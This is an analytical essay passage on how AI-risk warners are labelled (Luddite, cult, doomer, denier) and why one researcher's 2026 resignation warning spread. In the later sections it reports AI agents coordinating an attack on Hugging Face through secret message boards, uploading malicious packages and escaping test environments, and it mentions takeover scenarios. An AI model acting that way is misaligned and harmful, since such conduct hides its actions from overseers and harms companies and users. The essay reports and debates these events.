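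The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), on the book Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, noted that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed forecast is a good reason to discount his confidence now, but not to ignore his argument. As the reviewer wrote, someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

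Other reviewers disagreed about how much the man mattered. In a New York Times review quoted in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to spending time with "the most annoying students" from college. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* cared only whether the book's central claim was correct.

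Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say that their own work on AI will destroy the world, focused on Yudkowsky because, they complained, the AI safety community has a "central figure" but no standard argument to answer. They rightly asked what evidence his book contained. But Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster, and refuting him would not refute people who think it is merely possible.

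People who warn about AI but express uncertainty make duller characters. Katja Grace, a researcher whose Berkeley dinner parties recur in Marantz's article, put her p(doom) at "between ten and ninety per cent". She had also written a 10,000-word essay on slowing AI down that ended with "I could go either way." Such uncertainty doesn't fit the image of a prophet, and a reader who knows the field only through Yudkowsky would not expect it.

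### The Luddite

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced the nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. ITIF (2015) wrote that their modern successors wield "bad ideas" instead of sledgehammers and want a world largely free of risk and innovation. The ten nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, states that had banned red-light cameras, and Wyoming for "outlawing citizen science".

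ITIF nominated campaigners for a ban on killer robots separately, so it kept apart the two subjects that the Georgetown researchers' search terms later mixed. However, its press release (ITIF, 2015) named Stephen Hawking under both.

"Alarmists" won the "Luddite of the Year" award with 27% after a month of public voting, though ITIF (2016) did not say how many people had voted. Its president, Robert Atkinson, then largely withdrew the accusation against Hawking and Elon Musk: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. The Independent reported this concession in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, but its headline still named people like them as the winners.

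Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) pointed out that Musk was co-chairman of OpenAI, which had a billion dollars in backing. The article traced his nomination to an open letter with a thousand signatures, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. This sounds like the letter on autonomous weapons rather than the earlier one on making AI reliable, so the two subjects may have been confused again.

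The label leaves out how much most of these people wanted the technology. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of transhumanism, a movement whose members hope technology will transform the human body and mind and perhaps abolish death. Yudkowsky told Marantz that between the ages of 16 and 20 he wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible. He helped found his institute to hasten it, but changed his mind when he studied what might go wrong.

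Atkinson's insult accompanied a serious concern that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten politicians and the public into supporting less research. This could have happened even if the danger was real. Instead, investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade, and some of the warnings may have contributed to that growth. The profile in DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major investor, and that Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

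*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the computing society blog ACM Ubiquity, rejected the whole idea of a “Luddite” award, arguing that not all innovation is good. Calling someone a Luddite does not address the particular machine they object to. The original Luddites, English weavers and stocking-makers, had good reason to think that the new machines would lower their wages.

### The scientist who recants

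Geoffrey Hinton is harder to dismiss as a crank. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune headlined its article *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* and added in the headline that he "regrets his life's work" (Prakash, 2023).

The New York Times, which had the original interview, reported only that a part of Geoffrey Hinton regretted his life's work. The rest of what he told the newspaper doesn't fit well with the image of a repentant scientist. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. In Fortune's account, his main worries were fake text and images, lost jobs and misuse by "bad actors", although he also wanted companies to stop scaling up their systems until they knew whether they could control them.

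In December 2024, while in Stockholm to collect the Nobel Prize in physics, Hinton said he had no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), a Canadian Press story. He said he did wish he had thought about safety earlier, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected.

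The main change was in Geoffrey Hinton's forecast. Prakash reports that until shortly before he left Google, Hinton had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 or less. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, told Marantz about a similar change. Bengio had once thought extinction by AI about as likely as an asteroid strike, "a fraction of a fraction of a per cent", but after ChatGPT he saw how quickly models were improving and wondered whether the chance might be 10%. Marantz called the two men "evangelical decelerationists", which makes a revised estimate sound like a religious conversion.

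The portrait also leaves out how uncertain Hinton is. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called people who say everything will be fine crazy, and said people who think AI will inevitably take over are "crazy too". The press usually groups him with Yudkowsky, who comes close to holding that second view.

Journalists may prefer to write about remorse because it makes a better story. Marantz described a private screening of *Oppenheimer* in San Francisco in 2023. Before the film, Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, talked about the choices open to scientists who work on dangerous technology. Robert Wilson stayed on the atomic bomb project and later regretted it, while Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that the Nazis would not have a bomb. Marantz remarked that nobody is making a Hollywood blockbuster called "Rotblat".

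The portrait of the warner as an eminent scientist is the most relevant to the argument, because expertise is evidence. Hinton understands how neural networks learn, and his opinion about how fast they will improve should carry weight. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fears of extinction are badly mistaken, so the award isn't a reason to believe one of them over the other.

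In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objects that Hinton's views on AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands". He applies the same standard to an optimist, Demis Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, whose forecast that AI could end all disease in about a decade astonishes people who develop drugs. The objection is a reasonable warning about experts who speak outside their subject. It is weaker against the loss-of-control argument, which doesn't require machines to be conscious.

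Interviewers who revere the people who warn also tend to challenge them less. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus annotated the transcript with the challenges he thought the interviewer should have made. When Hinton said that neural networks "did work well" in the end, for example, Marcus replied that they still made random mistakes and nobody could trust them. Ball made a similar complaint about CNN's interview with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. When asked how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI break-in, and Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked him whether that was all he had.

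### The member of a cult

In 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen accused "the AI risk cult" of a "full-blown moral panic", as Marantz recounts. In September 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also dismissed the warnings. *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (Bolt, 2026) reported his remarks under a web address containing the words "the-ai-doomsday-cult". *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a column on the conservative site Blaze Media, targeted Anthropic two months later, the week after the company sold shares to the public. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and Palantir sells it, so both men have interests of their own.

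Much of this portrayal comes from profiles. Marantz's article describes people who live in group houses, hold secular rituals on Friday nights and debate the welfare of shrimp. Some had given away their savings because they expected money to be useless, or everyone to be dead, within a few years. Many cheerfully called themselves "weirdos".

But the same article describes behaviour that cults rarely allow. Grace, who used to work for Yudkowsky, told a reporter on the record that the way he talked about other people harmed healthy discussion. Her guests argued about whether intelligence was dangerous at all, and one pointed out that rabbits are more intelligent than myxomatosis, a viral disease that kills them. The word "cult" fits Anthropic even less well, since fewer than one in ten of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, although its head had.

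Wilcox's headline contains two accusations that are hard to reconcile, since cult members are supposed to believe what they say and people who exploit fear for gain need not, though people can sincerely believe something that is also good for business. Critics of the warnings disagree about whether the people giving them are sincere. Ball thinks that Coxon and others who gave warnings in September were. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

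The cult charge does raise one relevant point about the evidence. If people in a small, close community feel pressure to agree, a hundred of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching the same view separately. Some members admit feeling this pressure when they share their p(doom) with one another. This is a reason to be wary of estimates that circulate among friends, but it doesn't weaken arguments that outsiders can examine.

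### The comparison with religion

Scholars of religion have made a more careful version of the comparison. Robert Geraci set it out in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which despite its title is mainly about hope. He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found in them the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one to replace it soon, where they will live in perfected bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the corrupt thing is the weak and mortal human body, which people escape by moving their minds into machines.

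In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) starts from the same two authors and finds the same dream in their successors, who say that the world is broken, the body must die and the mind is limited, and that technology will fix all of this. In a 2019 article based on fieldwork among transhumanists and people who expect superintelligence, the anthropologist Beth Singler described both "existential hope" and "existential despair" about what is coming.

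Geraci and Singler study where these ideas come from and what they do for the people who hold them. Others use the comparison with religion to end the discussion. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian that the debate about AI was "really about religion", and that one doesn't want to criticise other people's religions. People who accept this polite-sounding reason never have to find out whether the argument is any good.

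Some of the parallels are real, but several of them would fit almost any forecast of disaster.

| Feature of apocalyptic religion | Is it true of warnings about AI? | Is it true of other forecasts of disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| The future holds either paradise or ruin | Yes for Bostrom, who expects people to transcend their condition or perish. No for those who fear more limited disasters | Rarely, as few of them offer a paradise |
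| A few people see what everyone else misses | Yes. Khatchadourian noticed this feeling at Bostrom's institute | Yes, for almost any early warning |
| Followers study a founding text | Partly. Eric Horvitz said that outsiders treated a paper by his friend Jack Good as "this Bible" | Sometimes |
| The stakes are so high that even a tiny chance should decide what people do | Yes for some of Bostrom's arithmetic. No for people who think the chance is large | Sometimes |
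| A higher power has already settled the outcome | No. Most of those who warn want people to prevent it | No |
| The faithful are saved and the wicked punished | No. In the worst case everyone dies | No |

The row about tiny chances recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Bostrom imagines a future in which trillions of digital minds live across the universe. Even if that future has only a 1% chance, he reasons, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of 1% would be worth vastly more than a billion present-day lives. He also knows that such reasoning can be treacherous, and wrote a dialogue about it in which Pascal meets a mugger from another dimension. But the wager has little to do with the warnings of 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says that the chance of extinction within a decade is above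 10%, which would matter even without counting trillions of future minds.

The comparison fails in the last two rows of the table. A religious apocalypse is good news for believers, who are certain that God will win. People who warn about AI offer no such comfort, and most think the outcome depends on what governments and companies do. Yudkowsky came closest to fatalism in 2022, when he announced a strategy of "death with dignity", but by 2025 he was touring with a book that called for a treaty.

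The comparison to religion can also be applied to people who embrace AI. *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likens the AI world to "an arcane religion" with its own priests, and the worshippers it describes are people devoted to their AI companions.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on a forum popular with the AI safety community, makes a psychological version of the argument. The writer's parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, population collapse, the Y2K computer bug, climate change and the Mayan calendar, and the father concluded that people project their fear of death onto the world. The Mayan prophecy was nonsense, but the climate is warming, and Y2K was a real fault that programmers spent years fixing. The father's explanation fits true and false alarms equally well, so it can't help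 anyone tell them apart. The post's title contains a better idea, which is to set a date when worried people will stop and reconsider.

Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed the theory now called the Big Bang, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the question through observation. Likewise, the more political TESCREAL critique traces fears about AI to transhumanism and related movements, but that origin does not show whether the fears are justified.

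A claim's origins matter when nothing else supports it. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". If a number really has no derivation, the habits and hopes of the community that produced it are among the few things a reader can use to judge it.

### The word "doomer"

All these people are most often called "doomers", a label that began in discussions of peak oil, the point at which world oil production would start to decline. Popik, who collects dated examples of American expressions, found the word in regular use on a peak oil forum from February 2005. One member classified the forum's best-known writers as optimists, moderates or doomers, and defined doomers as those who thought it was "all over for the human race".

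People on the forum were soon arguing about whether "doomer" was an insult. One wrote a post called "Being a happy doomer". Another refused to let a friend call himself a doomer, because nobody who believed that all effort was futile would go to so much trouble. The same objection applies to AI, since most of the people now called doomers spend their careers trying to prevent the catastrophe they warn about. Peak-oil websites had names like dieoff.org, and Hemenway (2010) admitted in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that a lot of people in the community did have "an apocalyptic bent", although many disliked the label.

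The word gained another meaning in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan drew the "doomer" as a gloomy young man in a dark hat who had stopped trying. Wiktionary's *doomer* connects this sense with a family of jokes based on "boomer", and The New Yorker made the same joke when it titled Marantz's article "O.K., Doomer". By then people had also used the word for pessimists about climate change, and after ChatGPT's release it became the usual name for pessimists about AI.

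Even people in the AI safety community don't agree on what "doomer" means. To some, a doomer is someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more. To others, it is anyone who thinks even a 5% chance is worth worrying about, or just a member of Yudkowsky's circle. In the profile reprinted by DT Next, Roose gives his own p(doom) as 5% to 10% and calls himself "a tame moderate", but the second definition would make him a doomer. The word also mixes up a belief about how likely disaster is with a policy of stopping AI development. Hinton and Yudkowsky are both called "doomers", although Hinton thinks nobody knows what will happen and Yudkowsky is almost certain of disaster.

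Some people in Berkeley use the word among themselves without malice. Others regard it as a slur, or as a way of ignoring an argument by labelling the person who makes it. Attempts to replace it have failed. Yudkowsky favoured "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few other people wanted to say it aloud.

Roose reported in 2025 that "doomer" had become a pejorative in Washington. The next year, Axios quoted President Donald Trump's phrase "I am the Hoax Buster" in a headline about his "war on AI doomers" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). PJ Media, a conservative site, used the same phrase in a headline that day and reported that Trump called the warnings a hoax and wanted only light regulation (Moran, 2026, *Trump Goes After AI Doomers*).

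"Hoax" is a more serious charge than "doomer" because it implies that the people giving the warning are lying, not just too gloomy. The charge can't be right about the break-ins, which the companies had admitted and outside investigators had documented before Trump spoke. If he meant only the predictions of extinction, "hoax" is a claim about the motives of the people who make them and doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

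### The sceptic as "denier"

On 14 September 2026, the day before those headlines, The Nation published the opposite portrait in Futrelle's (2026) *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Futrelle compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one means you can assume there are more. He had plenty of evidence that something had gone wrong. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through secret message boards, and security researchers said that OpenAI agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been on RubyGems but called their activity "benign".

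The picture above the article showed a humanoid robot, this time with Trump's face. The robot was a harmless talking machine from a United Nations summit.

Most readers know the word "denier" from arguments about climate change, where it means someone who refuses to accept extensive, settled evidence. It fits a person who says the break-ins never happened, but not Ball, whose article came out on the same day as Futrelle's. Ball accepts that OpenAI's models attacked another company and wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. He doubts that AI will cause extinction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the evidence on that subject insufficient to decide, so there is no settled finding yet for him to deny.

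Both writers think governments should regulate AI, but they disagree about what the Hugging Face attack means. Ball blames OpenAI's poor security, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins did, and adds that the operators could have switched the AI off at any time "had they been paying attention". Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who thought the incident was more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". She also doubted that people would get such a clear warning again in time, partly because future groups of agents might hide their tracks better. So the dispute is about whether people will be watching next time, and whether they will see anything if they are. Evidence could settle those questions, and the labels "doomer" and "denier" are irrelevant to them.

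The two labels were paired long before this. Popik records that in June 2011 a writer on a peak-oil site listed "doomers" and "alarmists" on one side of the debate and "deniers" on the other. Oil production kept rising and the predicted collapse did not come, so the people called deniers in that dispute were closer to the truth, unlike those called deniers in the dispute over global warming, who were wrong.

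## Why some warnings spread and others do not

Between May 2023 and September 2026, four researchers left AI companies and warned the public about where the industry was heading. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, was the most eminent. Jan Leike had led a safety team at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma was a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for only four months, yet senators responded to his warning within two days. Within a week, President Trump was calling such warnings a hoax.

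### Four departures

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reactions for Fortune and found a huge gap in views on X. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, later put Coxon's total at 169 million, about 28 times Leike's.

| | Hinton | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Google, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
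| Where he gave the warning | New York Times interview | Posts on X | Two-page letter on X | Wall Street Journal interview, then seven posts on X |
| Main point | General-purpose AI may come much sooner than he had thought | OpenAI was putting products before safety | The world is in peril from several crises at once | The labs are racing to build something their own staff think could kill everyone |
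| Reported views on X | None | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | Over 100 million in a day, 169 million in five |

Leike's post only loosely resembles Coxon's, though Lichtenberg describes the two as nearly identical. Leike criticized how one company was run, complaining that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma's letter had footnotes and dealt with "interconnected crises" well beyond AI, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which readers could understand without knowing anything about AI companies.

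The view counts are less exact than they look. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can supply several views without reading the post or agreeing with it. An Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), nevertheless reported 100 million views as 100 million people, and Lichtenberg reported them as 100 million accounts. Likes are closer to a measure of approval, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported about 700,000 of them when the post had 140 million views, or one for every 200 views. The periods also differ, since Sharma's figure covers 48 hours and Lichtenberg gives no period for Leike's. These problems could not account for the large gap between Coxon's count and the other two, but they make "28 times" too precise.

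No comparable number exists for Hinton, because he gave his warning to a newspaper. He might rank above Coxon if the measure were what governments did next. Within six weeks of his departure, the heads of three leading labs had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction and Rishi Sunak had announced the Bletchley summit. It is unclear how much Hinton contributed to either.

The four are also the cases people remember, so they are a poor sample of all the warnings from departing researchers. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, called the race to build general-purpose AI a "very risky gamble" and said no lab knew how to keep such a system working towards human goals (Fortune, 2025). Coxon said nearly the same thing more than a year and a half later, but Lichtenberg's list leaves Adler out. In the week Sharma resigned, Tech Brew counted at least four prominent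 people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, explained in The New York Times that she was leaving OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

### September 2026, day by day

Coxon's warning came after a week of others. The Wall Street Journal's exclusive about him, which the Greek site To Vima reprinted, mentions several. OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model represented artificial general intelligence. Sam Altman had told officials at a G20 summit that things would go "very wrong" with cybersecurity unless people acted urgently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On Sunday 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for what was coming and called for a coordinated slowdown.

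The Journal published its story just before 8 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 September, and Coxon began posting within 20 minutes, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative site. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had rarely used the account before, so he presumably had few followers to pass the message on.

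Senior colleagues backed Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quoted Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, who wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Hubinger's reply less than eight hours after the Journal's story appeared.

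The thread reached television on Wednesday, when Fox News and CNN interviewed Coxon. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) featured the Journal reporter who had broken the story. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that day, wrote that people would probably lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. By Thursday morning, Semafor had covered the story in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

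Politicians replied almost as quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had asked for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg called the response bipartisan, but the Daily Wire cited a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who had answered the thread with calls for regulation, and only three of the 22 were Republicans. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

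The heads of the companies joined in. Dario Amodei, whose employee had just resigned in protest, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. On Saturday 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development, and Altman supported it. Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

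On Monday NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" Trump spent the day posting about AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), another Associated Press story, quotes him calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also claimed that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres. That day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported.

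Trump added the robots himself. In the parts of the thread that the press quoted, Coxon wrote about "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire power and resources, but did not mention robots. A week after the phone call, Trump was still telling people that robots would not attack them any time soon. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) ran this beside a photograph of Melania Trump walking with a humanoid robot. The killer-robot narrative helps people who want to dismiss the loss-of-control argument, because the version seen in films is easier to laugh at.

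### Whistleblower or doomlord

Reporters all had much the same facts about Coxon, but they chose different labels and stressed different parts of his story.

Axios' *Scoop* featured a Wednesday interview with Jacob Coxon about his shares. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* expressed amazement that he got a Wikipedia article the day after he resigned.

| Outlet | What it called him | What it stressed |
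|---|---|---|
| To Vima, reprinting The Wall Street Journal | Researcher | He had joined Anthropic for its safety work and concluded that no company could do this responsibly alone |
| Huamani, for the Associated Press | Researcher | His three years at the two companies, and the summer's break-ins |
| Axios | Whistleblower | He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his |
| Gizmodo | "AI Doomlord" | His sudden fame, for saying something that was not news |
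| The Daily Wire | "Entry-level employee" | He had been at Anthropic for five months at most |

Axios and The Daily Wire portrayed Coxon in opposite ways based on his short time at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff have to work there for six months before they own any of their shares, so Coxon, who left after four, got none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. The Daily Wire portrayed him as a newcomer who had no standing to warn anyone after only four or five months there.

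Each portrait left out or played down some facts. Axios put the equity he gave up in its headline and mentioned further down that he still had shares in OpenAI, a detail Gizmodo's story omitted. The Daily Wire used the term "entry-level," which is hard to reconcile with the years he had already spent at OpenAI, where Gizmodo says he worked on GPT-4o. The Daily Wire also complained that the Journal did not reveal how new he was until the tenth paragraph, but this appears in the sixth paragraph of To Vima's reprint.

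Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" was generous, since the word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. His closest approach to a disclosure was his claim that executives who sound sensible in the press express much more fear in private. The conservative talk-show host Megyn Kelly's site also used the word, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), so the label was not limited to sympathisers on the left.

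The labels "doomlord" and "doomsayer", the second in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, make Coxon sound like a lone eccentric, even though a striking number of his superiors agreed with him. Coxon himself told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of the companies say the same things in public.

The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) wrongly called him a "safety researcher". He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable. That gave him a good view of how fast they were improving, but it did not make him an expert on whether anyone could control them.

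As the story spread, Coxon's words and Hubinger's became mixed up. The anchor of ABC's evening news attributed the 10% figure to "a former AI researcher", so viewers could miss the most newsworthy thing about it, which was that Hubinger, its source, still ran a team at Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) attributed Hubinger's time limit to Coxon in its headline. Coxon had said the end of the decade, which was a little over three years away if he meant 2029, so the misquotation was less alarming than his actual warning.

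### The critics

The most common complaint, that none of this was new, was true mainly for people who follow AI. Gizmodo's staff, for example, were "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what they considered old news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed earlier estimates by Hinton (a 10% to 20% chance of extinction), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Amodei (a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"), but also reported that millions of other people had just discovered that researchers routinely discuss such numbers.

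Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, objected that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling it what to do. Coxon had suggested that governments temporarily ban making models more capable, but that is not much help to an ordinary reader. Linehan (2026) similarly complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that press coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

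The Daily Wire asked how an AI system would get from hacking a website to killing everyone, and noted that operators keep most critical infrastructure physically separate from the internet. The question is fair, and a thread of seven posts did not answer it. Separation offers some protection but does not guarantee safety, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian site that was also physically separate from the internet.

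In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, was less shocked by Coxon than by the colleagues who agreed with him. Newport argued that the danger lies in one narrow kind of system, in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and repeats. This becomes hazardous when someone gives the program hacking tools, removes the model's safeguards, skips the usual checks on its actions, and leaves it running unwatched for days. He wrote that companies could stop building such systems with almost no loss of revenue.

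This is a sensible account of the summer's break-ins, but it doesn't address Hubinger's concern. In a passage that Newport did not quote, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he feared a future superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself. Newport doubts that language models can lead to one, so their real disagreement is about a forecast. Newport was also unfair in writing that the researchers had declared no interest in stopping, since Marks had written that many employees "desperately want to slow down".

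Ten days after Fox's evening news programme put Coxon on air, a Fox News column, *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), accused the other networks of offering viewers "forecasts, not facts".

Axios' founders made the most useful criticism in a note to their readers: the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's reply strongly corroborated Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because the replies contained no new measurement or experiment. Headlines about researchers "backing" or "reaffirming" the warning did not distinguish between evidence that researchers hold this belief and evidence that it is true. Axios' founders still thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models, which seems right.

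### Why Coxon and not the others

Coxon's warning had nearly every advantage. It followed the break-ins, insiders confirmed it overnight, the public had turned against data centres, a major newspaper had the story first, and the wording was blunt. With this many differences and only four cases, nobody can isolate the one that mattered, but some explanations fit the other warnings better than others.

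Coxon's own explanation was "a question of timing". He told Wired that the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments had made people listen. This explanation fits all four cases, since Hinton, Leike and Sharma spoke before those incidents. Nathan Lambert made a similar argument in his newsletter Interconnects, writing that a fairly innocuous event, one more researcher quitting over safety, had landed in a "powder keg".

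But the incidents can't be the whole explanation, because other people gave warnings in the same conditions. More than a thousand employees signed their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and by Lichtenberg's account it did not get this sort of response. Pachocki's post is an even closer comparison. He was far more senior than Coxon and wrote only two days earlier, when the incidents were just as fresh and data centres just as unpopular, yet the Journal gave him only a paragraph in its story about Coxon. His post has no published view count, however, and it may have made people more receptive to Coxon's warning.

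Coxon had given up a job and wrote about everyone dying, while Pachocki had not resigned and wrote about "the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence". Lambert's view that "fear sells" seems right here. A resignation also gives reporters an event, a date and a person to interview, which a blog post by someone staying in his job does not.

The insiders' replies probably mattered a great deal. Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport's reaction is an example of that effect. The reply also gave journalists a number, which Coxon had not. Lichtenberg describes no similar reply to Leike's or Sharma's posts. The heads of the labs supported Hinton, but their support came four weeks later, in a statement that wasn't about him. However, cause and effect may run both ways, because Hubinger might never have replied if the thread had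 not already been spreading.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the public was ready to think badly of AI companies. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not a political issue. Three separate trackers show American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, more than oppose a nuclear plant. By then, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to opposing parties and had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict it.

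This explanation accounts for the politicians' responses better than for the number of views. A candidate in the November elections had a good reason to share a thread attacking AI companies if voters were angry about their power bills. But the British politicians who responded did not answer to American voters, and Sanders had introduced his bill before Coxon resigned. No survey shows that the people who spread the thread cared about data centres. Anything else that grew between February and September, including the capabilities of the models, would fit the dates equally well.

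Some critics suspected that somebody had organised the whole thing. The Daily Wire called it an "op", and David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a "psyop" connected with the elections, according to Basu. The known facts show less than that. The Journal had its interview before Coxon posted, and within 15 minutes of the post, officers of three AI policy organisations had shared the thread. Since at least April, groups worried about AI escaping human control had also been recruiting people who make online videos. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where the video makers got advice on spreading the message. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with any third party.

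Giving one newspaper the story first is ordinary publicity, and Hinton had done it too. Professional campaigners for AI regulation would quickly share such a thread whether or not they knew it was coming. Planning may have helped the warning find its first readers, but Hitzig had a whole article in The New York Times without setting off anything comparable. Organisation alone is not enough, or the AI safety community would have managed this years earlier.

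### Was it an availability cascade?

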